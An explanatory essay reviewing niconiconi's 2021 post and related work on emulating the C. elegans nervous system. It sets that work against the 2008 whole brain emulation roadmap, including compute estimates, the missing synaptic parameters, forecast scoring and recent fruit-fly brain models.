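# niconiconi's review of C. elegans emulation and what it implies for brain-emulation routes to AGI

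## What niconiconi reported about emulating the worm

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a hypothetical technology that would run a brain as software, by scanning a particular brain in great detail and building a model from the scan that behaves in essentially the way the original would. A model that copies one individual, including what that individual has learned, is called an upload. The standard reference on WBE is Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), or "the roadmap" for short, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In October 2021, niconiconi, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, reported in *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* that nobody had emulated even a worm with 302 neurons, a decade after two projects had set out to do it.

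Sandberg and Bostrom take the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator runs one machine's programs on another by reproducing the first machine's low-level workings. They contrast it with simulation. A simulation has only some of the original's relevant properties and needs only to match its outward results, while an emulation has all of them and reproduces the causal process inside. A footnote in the roadmap makes this exact. Suppose the original has a state x, which changes according to a rule f and inputs I, and which produces outputs O by a rule g:

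x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and its own rules F and G simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original only if F = f as well, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. So a model can produce all the right behaviour and still not be an emulation, because it got there some other way. (Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the strict version fails for chaotic systems, which brains plausibly are. In practice they would settle for a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.)

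### Why people started with a worm

A human brain has about a hundred billion neurons, and a fruit fly has over a hundred thousand. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm one millimetre long, has 302, few enough that biologists have named every one. In 1986 John White and colleagues in Sydney Brenner's group published a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons, now called a connectome. They pieced it together from five worms, according to a 2025 retrospective in the magazine Asterisk by a researcher who works on simulating the animal.

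The worm suited the roadmap's central hypothesis. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that people could emulate a brain without understanding how the whole of it produces behaviour, if they had a complete database of low-level facts about it and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. For the worm, a good part of that database seemed to have been published already, and ordinary computers could easily handle 302 neurons.

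In *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking at Progress on C. elegans* (2011), Jeff Kaufman, who posts on LessWrong as jefftk, asked whether somebody should have uploaded a nematode by then, since the wiring map had been available for 25 years. He found three attempts at a complete simulation in the literature, and described them more fully in a reworked version of the post on his blog, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011).

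In the late 1990s, the NemaSys project at the University of Oregon planned to model the worm's body, every neuron, every synapse and a full set of senses. Kaufman could find no paper on the simulation and couldn't tell whether the project was ever funded. The Perfect C. elegans Project published an initial report in 1998, but Kaufman found nothing later. A group at Hiroshima University got furthest, around 2004. Their simulated worm backed away when poked on the head, as a real worm does. But they didn't know the strengths of the connections between its neurons, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to find strengths that produced this behavior. Kaufman called this "kind of cheating", and he was right by the roadmap's definition, because there was no reason to think the simulation matched the worm's internal workings as well as its behavior.

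Kaufman had expected to find a success and came away much more pessimistic. He wrote on LessWrong that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" off. In the blog version, he guessed that a worm simulation would take about ten more years on top of the fifteen already spent, and that a human would need perhaps a hundred times as much discovery, which gives 2,500 years. Early successes might attract ten times as many researchers, reducing the estimate to 250 years. He allowed for "huge uncertainties" and concluded only that nobody would be uploaded this century.

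Researchers were divided on whether the worm was the right place to start. Kaufman wrote to Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist working on brain scanning. Hayworth replied that David Hall, one of the scientists behind the worm's wiring data, had advised against simulating the worm from the existing datasets, because for many synapses nobody even knew whether the connection excites the next neuron or inhibits it. Hayworth thought a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be far easier. Stephen Larson, then a neuroscience graduate student in San Diego, disagreed. He pointed out that the retina had no connectome yet and that biologists were still arguing about its cell types. He also thought a simulation was worth building before the data were complete, since it would give researchers a place to put the missing values and make the gaps obvious.

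### OpenWorm, Nemaload and a forecast

Larson had a stake in this because he was coordinating OpenWorm, an open-source project that grew out of the engineer Giovanni Idili's New Year's resolution, tweeted on 1 January 2010, to simulate the worm's whole brain. In the comments under Kaufman's post, Larson announced that the group had just published a structural model of all 302 neurons in NeuroML, a standard language for describing neurons to a computer. The group planned to add the connectome and whatever was known about the neurons' biophysics, then connect the result to a simulated soft body. If the body moved like a worm, that would suggest the simulated neurons were behaving roughly as they should.

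David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, proposed a different plan in the same comments. He thought the connectome was not much help, and compared it to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols erased and only the wires left. A modeller also needs the parameters, meaning the strengths, signs, thresholds and timings that the wiring map leaves out, and Dalrymple wanted to get them from living worms. His project, Nemaload (for "nematode upload"), relied on optogenetics, a way of engineering chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. The worm's neurons would also give off light when active. An automated rig would stimulate single neurons thousands of times, record how the rest of the network responded, and use a statistical model to choose the next experiment. This is easier because the worm is transparent and nearly clonal. The worm also acts as a cylindrical lens, which makes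 the work harder, but Dalrymple expected to get around that with optics and computation.

Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years and said he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. The writer gwern asked for a prediction precise enough to register on PredictionBook, a site for recording forecasts. Dalrymple gave 76% confidence that a "complete functional simulation of the C. elegans nervous system will exist" on 8 June 2014, and 99.8% confidence that one would exist on 1 January 2020.

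Other commenters thought the second figure far too high, and one asked to bet against it. Dalrymple broke down the remaining 0.2% into about 0.04% for some event that disrupted neuroscience or civilisation, and 0.16% for the worm being so hard to emulate that it took eight years. He agreed that this was probably the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take, and said that knowing about it did not make it go away. When a commenter asked how anyone would judge "complete" or "functional", he declined to work out a test because he already had his own, which was whether the result felt satisfying to him. The forecast was therefore less precise than it looked, but it was wrong on any reading. niconiconi later wrote that nobody had entered the two predictions on PredictionBook, but the thread under Kaufman's review links to both entries, and a later comment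 there reports that both had been marked wrong.

### The 2014 follow-up

By the end of 2014, some news outlets were reporting that the worm had been emulated. People connected with OpenWorm had used a model of its nervous system to control a small robot, and Smithsonian magazine ran the headline *We've Put a Worm's Mind in a Lego Robot's Body*. Kaufman replied on Christmas Day with *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014). He wrote that the robot could do some of the things a worm does, but its builders had not taken the connection strengths from a real worm. They seemed to have set every connection to plus one or minus one, and he couldn't work out how they had chosen the signs.

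He also objected that none of the existing models could learn. A real worm can learn that a certain temperature means food and then seek that temperature out. It grows no new neurons or connections when it does this, so it must be changing the strengths of the connections it already has. The models couldn't do this because they all kept those strengths fixed.

Kaufman then proposed a test for a real upload. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in another, scan both groups, and check whether each simulated worm responds as its original did. Ideally the simulated worms could also keep learning. A generic worm simulation would fail this test, however lifelike it was, because the simulated worms from both groups would respond the same way.

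A reader of the LessWrong copy of that post asked what else was needed, and the replies eventually turned to Nemaload. Kaufman believed Dalrymple had stopped work on it. He quoted Dalrymple saying on Quora that with a million dollars of seed money, he would not have had to cancel the project when he did.

### The 2021 post and its three updates

niconiconi had read about the worm projects on Wikipedia about ten years earlier and taken them for a coming milestone of transhumanism. In early 2020 the subject came to mind again, apparently stuck, and niconiconi decided to find out why. The post went up on 1 October 2021, a month before Kaufman's ten years for a worm simulation ran out.

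The first version of niconiconi's post was bleak and fairly thin. Neither OpenWorm nor Nemaload had produced a simulation that behaved like the worm. Larson had told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to its goal, and niconiconi could find no breakthrough from Dalrymple before Nemaload ended. The post closed by quoting Kaufman's "hundreds of years" and asking readers what had gone wrong.

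The main finding has held up. In 2025, the Asterisk retrospective still called simulating the worm an open problem and attributed OpenWorm's lack of substantial progress to missing data. OpenWorm never shut down. Its news page says the team attended the main *C. elegans* conference in Glasgow in June 2023 and met groups whose new recordings might help constrain the model.

One date in the post looks wrong. niconiconi writes that Dalrymple left Nemaload in 2012, and Asterisk gives the same year. But *David Dalrymple Update On Project NEMALOAD*, published by the technology blog 33rd Square in July 2013, showed him demonstrating a viewer for three-dimensional recordings of worm neurons, with funding from the Thiel Foundation. Project Nemaload's GitHub page dates the work to "circa 2011–2013", and most of the code there last changed in the second half of 2013. The code includes display software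 for a microscope, a program that infers a worm's posture from images, and a toy network of simulated neurons for testing the mathematics. These are tools for the experiment Dalrymple had described, and he seems to have been building them for longer than niconiconi reported.

Within a week the post had three updates. The first responded to a commenter who had asked whether Dalrymple ever built his recording device and, if not, whether the cause was an unforeseen difficulty or just a lack of people and money. In it, niconiconi added Kaufman's 2014 post, which the original had missed, and the Quora remark about seed money. niconiconi now concluded that a working model needs recordings from living worms, that the technology for making them was undeveloped, and that nobody was paying to develop it.

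The second update cited a talk at a 2020 workshop run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. According to an attendee, the speaker said that he had failed to model the worm for technical reasons, and that the necessary technology could now be built but wouldn't be, for lack of interest. This is weak evidence, because the attendee admitted to misremembering another part of the talk. The attendee had written that the speaker thought it was good that nobody had modelled the worm so precisely. Dalrymple replied to the write-up, confirming that he was the speaker but saying that he had never thought this and wished more neuroscientists were working on it.

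The third update changes the picture most. By then Dalrymple had replied to niconiconi's post, explaining why so few people had worked on the problem and why there was so little money for it. niconiconi now called this a main reason for the slow progress, added that things were "getting better now", and linked to a list of recent work. Another commenter had described newer simulations and what had become of OpenWorm. The post still has "No Progress" in its title, so anyone who knows only the title has missed niconiconi's change of mind.

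### What the post was for

niconiconi's post, their first on LessWrong, did far better than they expected. It collected a hundred upvotes within days, the site's editors promoted it to the front page, and it later won a prize. One reviewer then marked it down as a poor piece of world modelling. niconiconi didn't dispute that, but replied that the post was only a review of research on the worm and a request for information, and was "not, at all, intended as an exercise of forecasting". niconiconi also admitted that the first version had missed both the 2014 review and the account of the workshop talk, which were already on LessWrong, and said they would have searched more patiently if they had expected so many readers.

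The same reply mistakenly thanks "jefftk" as the lead researcher of one of the projects for answering questions in person. Kaufman reviewed the field and led neither project. The third update makes clear that the project leader who answered was Dalrymple.

niconiconi made no argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. When a commenter suggested that the lack of progress on emulation might be a good thing, niconiconi was puzzled and asked whether LessWrong's culture had changed. The connection to AI, and to the roadmap, comes from Kaufman. His 2011 review opens by noting that the economist Robin Hanson considered emulation the most likely route to artificial intelligence, and that Sandberg and Bostrom had drawn up a plan for getting there. niconiconi quoted that review at length but started from its second paragraph,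 so neither Hanson nor the roadmap appears in the 2021 post.

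## Which steps of the 2008 roadmap the worm record tests

Sandberg and Bostrom split brain emulation into three steps. Scanning turns the brain into images, translation turns the images into a software model, and simulation runs the model with a body and surroundings. They expected scanning to use dead tissue, which a machine would cut into thin slices and photograph under a microscope. The images must therefore contain everything the model needs, except what researchers have already learned from living animals.

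For the worm, biologists had done most of the scanning by 1986, and computers were probably fast enough for the simulation by the 1990s. The effort failed at translation, the step between the two, because the wiring map does not include the parameters the simulation needs.

### Levels and milestones

Sandberg and Bostrom grade success by level, from a list of parts up to a copy of one individual. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the field seventeen years later, and the last column below sets their findings on the worm against each level. (The roadmap has three more levels, for filling a social role, being conscious and being the same person, but Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave those aside.)

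| Level | What it requires | The worm so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, parts list | Every object at a chosen size scale, with its properties and interactions | Every neuron has a name, but most lack electrical measurements |
| 1b, complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of the whole brain | Done, with about ten datasets from different animals |
| 2, brain database | The scan and the parts list together, with an entry for each object | Wiring without most of the parameters |
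| 3, functional emulation | A simulation of the objects in the database that shows a substantial range of basic activity, such as sleep or waking | Partial models that reproduce some movement |
| 4, species generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and learning | Not reached |
| 5, individual emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other | Not reached |

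A level 3 model has to simulate the objects in the level 2 database. So a simulated worm that crawls convincingly hasn't reached level 3 if its connection strengths came from a learning algorithm. J Thomas Moros, a commenter on niconiconi's post, distinguished simulating a generic worm from uploading a particular one, which is level 5.

Kaufman's 2014 proposal to train worms before scanning them is a test for level 5. Without training, worms are so alike that it would be hard to tell which one an emulation had copied. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested much the same test in 2008, for a snail or an insect.

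One milestone in the 2008 roadmap is a "complete inventory" of a nervous system, covering the electrophysiology of its cells and synapses as well as its wiring. The roadmap's example is *C. elegans*, but nobody has completed the worm's inventory. The next milestones are an automated pipeline that turns a piece of tissue into a model and then an emulation of part of a brain, such as a retina. After that comes a whole animal with a fixed set of neurons, with *C. elegans* again the example. The remaining milestones are an insect or snail that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and a human.

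Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote, however, that the first animal emulated might be a more complex invertebrate than the worm. They noted that the worm's electrophysiology was missing, probably because its neurons are so small and hard to investigate, and they named freshwater snails and fruit flies as promising alternatives. That hedge looks sensible now that whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce some known circuit activity.

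### How much computing a worm needs

A commenter on niconiconi's post estimated that emulating the worm would take about 3 billion operations a second, or about 10 million for each of its 302 neurons. Another commenter, slugbait93, corrected the assumption about a single neuron, saying that an artificial network needs five to eight layers of 256 units each to imitate one.

To redo the estimate, suppose that every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, and that the whole thing updates once a millisecond. Each layer then costs about 256 × 256 multiplications per update, and the worm as a whole needs:

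302 × (5 to 8) × 256² × 1,000 ≈ 100 to 160 billion multiplications a second

This is thirty to fifty times the first estimate, but one consumer graphics card still has many times the capacity needed. The roadmap's own figures give a similar result. Sandberg and Bostrom quote a figure of 1,200 operations per millisecond per neuron for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for a neuron's electrical activity. For 302 neurons, that is about 0.36 billion operations a second. Dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies this by 1,000 to 10,000, which is still within reach of a good graphics card.

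Zanichelli and colleagues agree that ordinary consumer hardware is enough for the worm. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, fitted all 302 neurons of an OpenWorm-derived model onto one chip, Intel's Loihi 2, whose circuits communicate in spikes, as many neurons do. Their models ran with 514 to 1,211 times less delay than on NEURON, a conventional neural simulator. But they checked the chip's output against NEURON's and not against a worm, so the chip runs the model much faster without supplying the parameters it was already missing.

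### The missing parameters

Dalrymple's analogy of a circuit diagram with the component symbols erased describes well what went wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce the neuroscientist Henry Markram's list of the missing details, which includes the types and locations of ion channels in each neuron and, for each synapse, its conductance, its probability of releasing transmitter, how quickly it weakens with repeated use, and how it changes over the long term.

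Kaufman described a much simpler model in 2014, in which a neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Even that model needs a weight for every connection and a threshold for every neuron, and nobody could measure those in a real worm. Commenters pointed out that real worms are more complicated than the model. One doubted that a single number could describe a synapse, and a comment on Kaufman's thread said that worm neurons don't fire the way mammalian neurons do. The comment about firing is mostly right. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers think that only a few of the worm's neurons produce spikes, while many others pass on signals that vary smoothly in strength.

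Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap expected emulation to work at a level of detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that tracks the chemicals involved in each cell's metabolism. A spiking network describes the worm poorly, so a modeller probably has to start at the next finer level, with ion channels, currents and voltages. Those are the measurements most lacking for the worm.

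Better image analysis won't necessarily help, because it can't recover differences that the image doesn't show. In mammalian cortex, the shape of a synapse gives some indication of whether it excites or inhibits. But Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that "silent" synapses, which lack a receptor they need to respond normally, look the same as working ones under an electron microscope.

Recording from living worms is also difficult. Patch-clamp recording, which measures a cell's electrical activity directly, requires dissecting an immobilised worm and reaches only one or a few cells at a time. Calcium imaging, which detects a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron is active, covers many more cells but is slow. Recording alone also leaves cause and effect unclear, since two neurons that are active together might be driving one another or both responding to a third. This is why Dalrymple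 wanted to stimulate neurons one at a time.

To emulate learning, a modeller needs the connection strengths at the time of the scan and also the rule that changes them. A later comment under Kaufman's post describes these as two separate, unsolved problems. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a human emulation with fixed synapses would probably be badly confused and unable to form new long-term memories.

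### Why averaging over many worms may not work

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that early emulations might measure a few parameters in each of many animals and combine the results, if the species' neurons can be identified from one individual to the next. Worms are nearly clonal and have a consistent neuron count, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies in which 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections could differ between worms of the same age and sex.

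Averaging can also fail for a mathematical reason, even when every measurement is correct. Sandberg and Bostrom cite fitting experiments in which very different sets of conductances gave the same neural activity, but the sets that worked lay in narrow regions, with many that failed in between. As a toy example, suppose a cell works only when two of its conductances multiply to 4. One worm has the values 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1, so both cells work. Averaging them gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a model built from the averages doesn't work.

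It is unclear how much this matters for the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues count the worm's uniformity as an advantage because it lets researchers pool data from several animals, but they say nobody yet knows what the variation in synapses means for simulation. Recording everything from the same individual would avoid the problem, but such datasets are very rare in any species.

### What researchers have measured since

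Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) eventually ran something close to Dalrymple's experiment. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, they used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head while recording the other neurons by calcium imaging. For 23,433 pairs of neurons, they measured the signal's direction, strength and timing, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. These pairs are about two thirds of the 35,156 possible ordered pairs (188 × 187) among the 188 head neurons in the atlas, and about a quarter of those among all 302 neurons in the worm.

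This took new tools. *TWISP*, a paper on a worm strain engineered for such experiments, explains that the usual combinations of light-sensitive switches and activity sensors were poorly suited to measurements across a whole nervous system. One difficulty is that the light used to read neurons can also activate them accidentally.

Randi and colleagues found that signals travelled differently than anatomy-based models had predicted. By repeating measurements in mutant worms, they traced part of the difference to extrasynaptic signalling, in which molecules released by one neuron reach another without a synapse between them. A model built only from the wiring diagram would therefore miss some signals, even if it had the right strength for every synapse. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry many of the extrasynaptic signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues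 found no simulation that included them.

The atlas alone doesn't fill in the missing symbols on the circuit diagram either. If activating neuron A raises activity in neuron C, the signal may have gone through B. The measurement combines every route from A to C, so a modeller still has to work out what each synapse contributed. But modellers can check their work against the atlas. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, researchers stimulated simulated neurons one at a time and compared the resulting map with the one from Randi and colleagues. Their model covers a core group of neurons involved in moving forward and backward. Another recent model, in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, leaves out extrasynaptic signalling, which the researchers acknowledge as a difference from the atlas.

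Zanichelli and colleagues describe other gaps in the data. The widest recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 moving worms, each recorded for 16 minutes at fewer than two measurements a second. Connectomes often miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells.

The best recent models show the effect of these gaps. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, connects 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body and surroundings, and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm seeking a chemical. Its builders checked five of the neurons against patch-clamp recordings, assigned parameters to the rest by functional group, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled real recordings. This is a big improvement on the Hiroshima simulation from two decades earlier because the builders fitted the model to neural activity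 and not just to behaviour. However, they still had to fit the synapses.

Also in 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict activity recorded from 284 worms, without modeling the worms' biology. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. If the trend in their results continued, extending the predictions from 20 time steps to 180 would take data from roughly 8,400 worms. Even with perfect predictions, such a network would be a simulation rather than an emulation by the roadmap's definition, because its internal workings differ from the worm's.

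### The roadmap's assumptions

The worm hasn't worked as a test of the idea that nobody needs to understand a whole brain to emulate it, because nobody has had the complete database that the idea depends on. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued against this idea. Sandberg and Bostrom made a weaker claim than people sometimes remember. They wrote that emulation needs some functional understanding, if only to know which data are relevant, and the neuropeptides are a fair example of why.

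A second assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, is that a brain's behaviour can be predicted at some manageable scale without following the finer detail below it. Physicists can predict the behaviour of a laser's light this way, without following each atom, but they can't do the same for a turbulent fluid, because small disturbances keep growing into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains had no such scale. The failure to emulate the worm reveals little about whether one exists, because a model with invented parameters can fail even at the right scale.

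*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* assumes that researchers can understand the individual components well enough to simulate them accurately, and the worm does cast some doubt on this. But the roadmap's chapter on complications had already warned that modelling chemical modulation was probably crucial and would be a sizeable challenge. As an example of the surprises still to come, it cites a 2008 discovery that worms use protons as a signal in the rhythm of defecation.

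### Reading the dates again

The best-known dates in the roadmap are for hardware that could run a human brain. For each degree of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the number of operations needed, then extended the trend in computer prices until $1 million would buy enough. An electrophysiological simulation, for example, has 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per step, and runs 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10²² operations a second. They used two price trends because supercomputers were getting cheaper faster than ordinary computers.

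| Detail of the model | Enough memory | Enough processing, ordinary computers | Enough processing, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolism | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |

(The figures for spiking networks multiply out to 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the roadmap has 10¹⁸. Correcting this would add about four years on the faster trend or six on the slower one.)

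Sandberg and Bostrom scaled their estimates for other animals by the number of synapses, and the same method gives a date for the worm. The worm has about 5,000 chemical synapses, and a human has 10¹⁵, about 200 billion times as many. On their trends, hardware for an electrophysiological model of the worm became affordable in about 1991 for supercomputers and 1996 for ordinary computers. That was about thirty years ago, and there is still no emulation. The calculation is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that the hardware date has long passed.

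So the years in the table are best read as estimates of when computing power stops being the obstacle. Sandberg and Bostrom labelled them "earliest year" and warned that they were very uncertain, which was fair. They are less careful in their conclusion to the same chapter, where they write that full human emulations should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough, dropping the condition that the parameters for those models are available. Hardware could still be a problem for human emulation. Kaufman thought in 2014 that slower progress in computing had already made the prospects for emulation substantially worse.

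Some of the roadmap's other statements don't fit the worm record. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the bottleneck seemed to be in processing and interpreting images more than in the availability of data. They were discussing scan images, and they counted parameter estimation as interpretation, but the worm's modellers were short of measurements that better interpretation of the existing images couldn't have supplied. Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote that no single technology had to come first for the others to advance, but work on the worm first needed tools for stimulating and recording neurons together. They saw no obstacles to attempting an invertebrate emulation in 2008, and people were free to attempt one, but the missing measurements were an obstacle to completing it.

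Sandberg and Bostrom had nonetheless identified the main difficulty. At the end of the chapter on interpreting scans, they call parameter estimation the hardest and least understood issue, and say researchers must at least tentatively resolve it to know whether emulation is viable. In the closing discussion they call for a research push on it, but name computing power and money for scanning facilities as the likeliest constraints on large simulations. Someone who read only that discussion would have been misled about the main difficulty.

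The order in which the steps mature also affects how much warning people would get. If computing came last, Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulations of gradually larger animals. If interpretation came last, as in the worm's case, they thought progress could be sudden, because the computers and microscopes would already exist.

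## How far the worm's failure should move estimates for humans

niconiconi closed with Kaufman's "probably hundreds of years", although Kaufman had by then softened it to nobody being uploaded this century. Both versions argue from a small case to a large one: people couldn't manage 302 neurons, so a hundred billion must be very far away. The strength of that argument depends on why they failed with the worm, and on whether a worm is a good guide to larger brains.

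Kaufman reached his estimate of 250 years for a human by multiplying the worm's 25 years by 100, for the extra discovery a human would need, and dividing by ten, for extra researchers. He explains in footnotes that the 100 leaves out computers and scanners because they seemed to be improving quickly on their own. With a multiplier of 10, the same calculation gives 25 years, and with 1,000 it gives 2,500. The worm record can be used to check the 25 years but not the multiplier, which affects the estimate more.

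### Rockets and a Mars colony

One commenter under niconiconi's post, whose account no longer exists, objected with an analogy to rocket landings. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, and the commenter thought similar guidance could have landed a rocket on its tail at around the same time. SpaceX first managed it in 2015. The commenter asked whether, if a poorly funded lab had promised in 1970 to do it by 1980 and failed, anyone should have moved the expected date to "centuries".

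Kaufman replied that the fair comparison was a Mars colony. He also thought that even if somebody uploaded a worm in 2042, uploading a human would still be at least 58 years away.

Both of them have a point. A missed deadline at a poor lab is little evidence that the task itself is hard, and finishing a small task may still leave a much larger one far off. But neither point implies a date. Kaufman's 58 years run from 2042 to 2100, so the figure seems to restate his "not this century" rather than provide a separate estimate. The commenter picked a project that eventually worked, but a fair sample of projects that missed their deadlines would include many that never did.

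Other commenters compared progress on emulation to a step function, a maze and the history of deep learning. In all three, a long period without visible results can be followed by rapid progress or by another such period, so these comparisons justify widening an estimate more than shortening it.

### Dalrymple's account of the stall

Dalrymple himself said the effort failed because hardly anyone had tried. He wrote that very little work took place from 2014 to 2017. The project needed roughly $1 million, but the grants were on the order of $10,000 and $100,000.

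He also explained why academics had not taken it up. A life scientist's career benefits most from a project that advances a single specialty, is likely to produce a meaningful scientific result or a tool other labs want, and is easy to connect to a major disease. Nemaload did badly on all three. It needed advances in worm genetics, optics, computer vision and modelling at the same time. Success would mainly have shown that neural dynamics encode learned behaviour, which most neuroscientists already believed. It was also hard to present an uploaded worm as a step towards treating a disease.

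This account comes from a project leader explaining why his own project stalled. The $1 million figure is probably too low, since it comes from someone who had been 99.8% sure of success by 2020. But the general picture fits what Sandberg and Bostrom expected. Their roadmap sorts the necessary technologies by who has a reason to pay for them. Consumer markets fund faster computers, and ordinary research funds better microscopes. A few areas have almost no customer besides brain emulation, including measuring functional properties from images and estimating parameters automatically. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that these areas needed the most support and were the hardest to forecast, because they had few researchers and weak incentives for development.

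Another remark in the roadmap supports the opposite conclusion. If scanning or computing is the bottleneck, extra money can fairly easily scale up the facilities, but limitations in neuroscience understanding are "less responsive to investment". Money can buy the equipment and staff to measure the worm's missing parameters, but knowing which ones to measure requires understanding. Randi and colleagues eventually stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and found signals travelling outside the synapses. A fully funded Nemaload would probably have produced something like their atlas several years earlier, but it would still have been some way from an emulation.

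### Illustration: scoring the forecast

Dalrymple's forecast for 2020 left a 0.2% chance that no complete simulation would exist. Someone who had simply said 50% would have left a 50% chance. The second forecaster gave the actual outcome

0.5 / 0.002 = 250

times as much probability. A reader who started out equally inclined to trust either forecaster should now favour the coin-flipper by 250 to 1.

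The 2014 miss adds no evidence against Dalrymple beyond the 2020 miss, even though he had given 76% to success by 2014. If no simulation existed in 2020, none existed in 2014 either, so the chance of missing both dates is just the 0.2% chance of missing the second. Together, the two forecasts imply that after a miss in 2014, the chance of a miss in 2020 was only 0.2 / 24, or about 0.8%. Anyone who stuck to the forecasts after the first miss would therefore still have been 99% confident of success by 2020, although the project had already stopped.

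The score measures Dalrymple's forecasting and is only indirect evidence about worms. When he broke down his 0.2%, he assigned none of it to running out of money, which he says is a large part of what happened.

### Illustration: failure after full effort and after token effort

Now suppose that emulating the worm is either "hard", in which case any attempt in the period fails, or "tractable", and that the two are equally likely to begin with. Let q be the chance that an attempt fails even though the problem is tractable. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

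P(hard | failure) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

If researchers made a full effort, which would fail on a tractable problem only 10% of the time, then q = 0.1 and the probability of "hard" rises from 50% to about 91%. If they made a token effort, which would fail on a tractable problem 90% of the time, then q = 0.9 and the probability rises only to about 53%.

If NemaSys, the Perfect C. elegans Project, the Hiroshima group, OpenWorm and Nemaload count as five independent token efforts, q becomes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the probability of "hard" is about 63%. Even that overstates the case for pessimism, because the attempts all lacked much the same measurements and so weren't really independent.

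These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the disagreement depends on. Kaufman counted calendar years since the first project began, while Dalrymple argues that little work was done in most of those years. The record up to 2017 looks closer to token effort. More groups have since recorded from worms, so the lack of an emulation in 2026 is somewhat stronger evidence than the lack of one was in 2021.

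If emulating the worm is hard, emulating a human almost certainly is too, but human emulation could still take centuries even if the worm turns out to be tractable. So rejecting the worm as evidence of difficulty is not a reason to expect human uploads soon.

### The fruit fly as another test

The argument from the worm also depends on smaller brains being emulated before larger ones. Kaufman wrote in 2011 that the fruit fly, with around a hundred thousand neurons, was "more than we can handle right now". Work on emulating the fly has since moved ahead of work on the worm in some respects.

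In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, reimplemented it on twelve neuromorphic chips and set out its equations. Every neuron follows the same two:

τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g,  τₛ dg/dt = −g

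Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value, and g is the input from other neurons, which fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds. When v rises 7 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires, resets and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. Each spike adds 0.275 millivolts to the receiving neuron's g for every synapse from the sending neuron, or subtracts it if the sending neuron is inhibitory. Under these equations, one spike alone can make a resting neuron fire only if about 160 synapses connect the two neurons, so most neurons fire only when many inputs arrive close together.

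The model therefore has almost none of the parameters that the worm's modellers were missing. The connectome supplies the synapse counts. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter from the electron microscope images, and from the transmitter it predicts whether the neuron excites or inhibits other neurons. The only free parameter was the 0.275 millivolts, which Shiu and colleagues set so that sugar input would activate the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model then predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

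This partly supports Hayworth, who told Kaufman in 2011 that a larger but better characterised system might be easier to emulate than the worm, and that visible clues to a synapse's sign would become clearer as people combined imaging with recording. But the model covers much less than an emulation would. All its neurons have identical properties and no internal structure, and it has no hormones, hunger or arousal. It also can't learn, because its synapses never change strength.

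The map Shiu and colleagues used stops at the fly's brain, so a modeller can't follow a signal down to the muscles. Two newer maps remove that obstacle by including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. One, of a female, appeared in Nature in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The other, from Berg and colleagues, covers a male's central nervous system and came out as a preprint in October 2025. Neither map records how the neurons behave electrically or how chemical modulators alter their activity.

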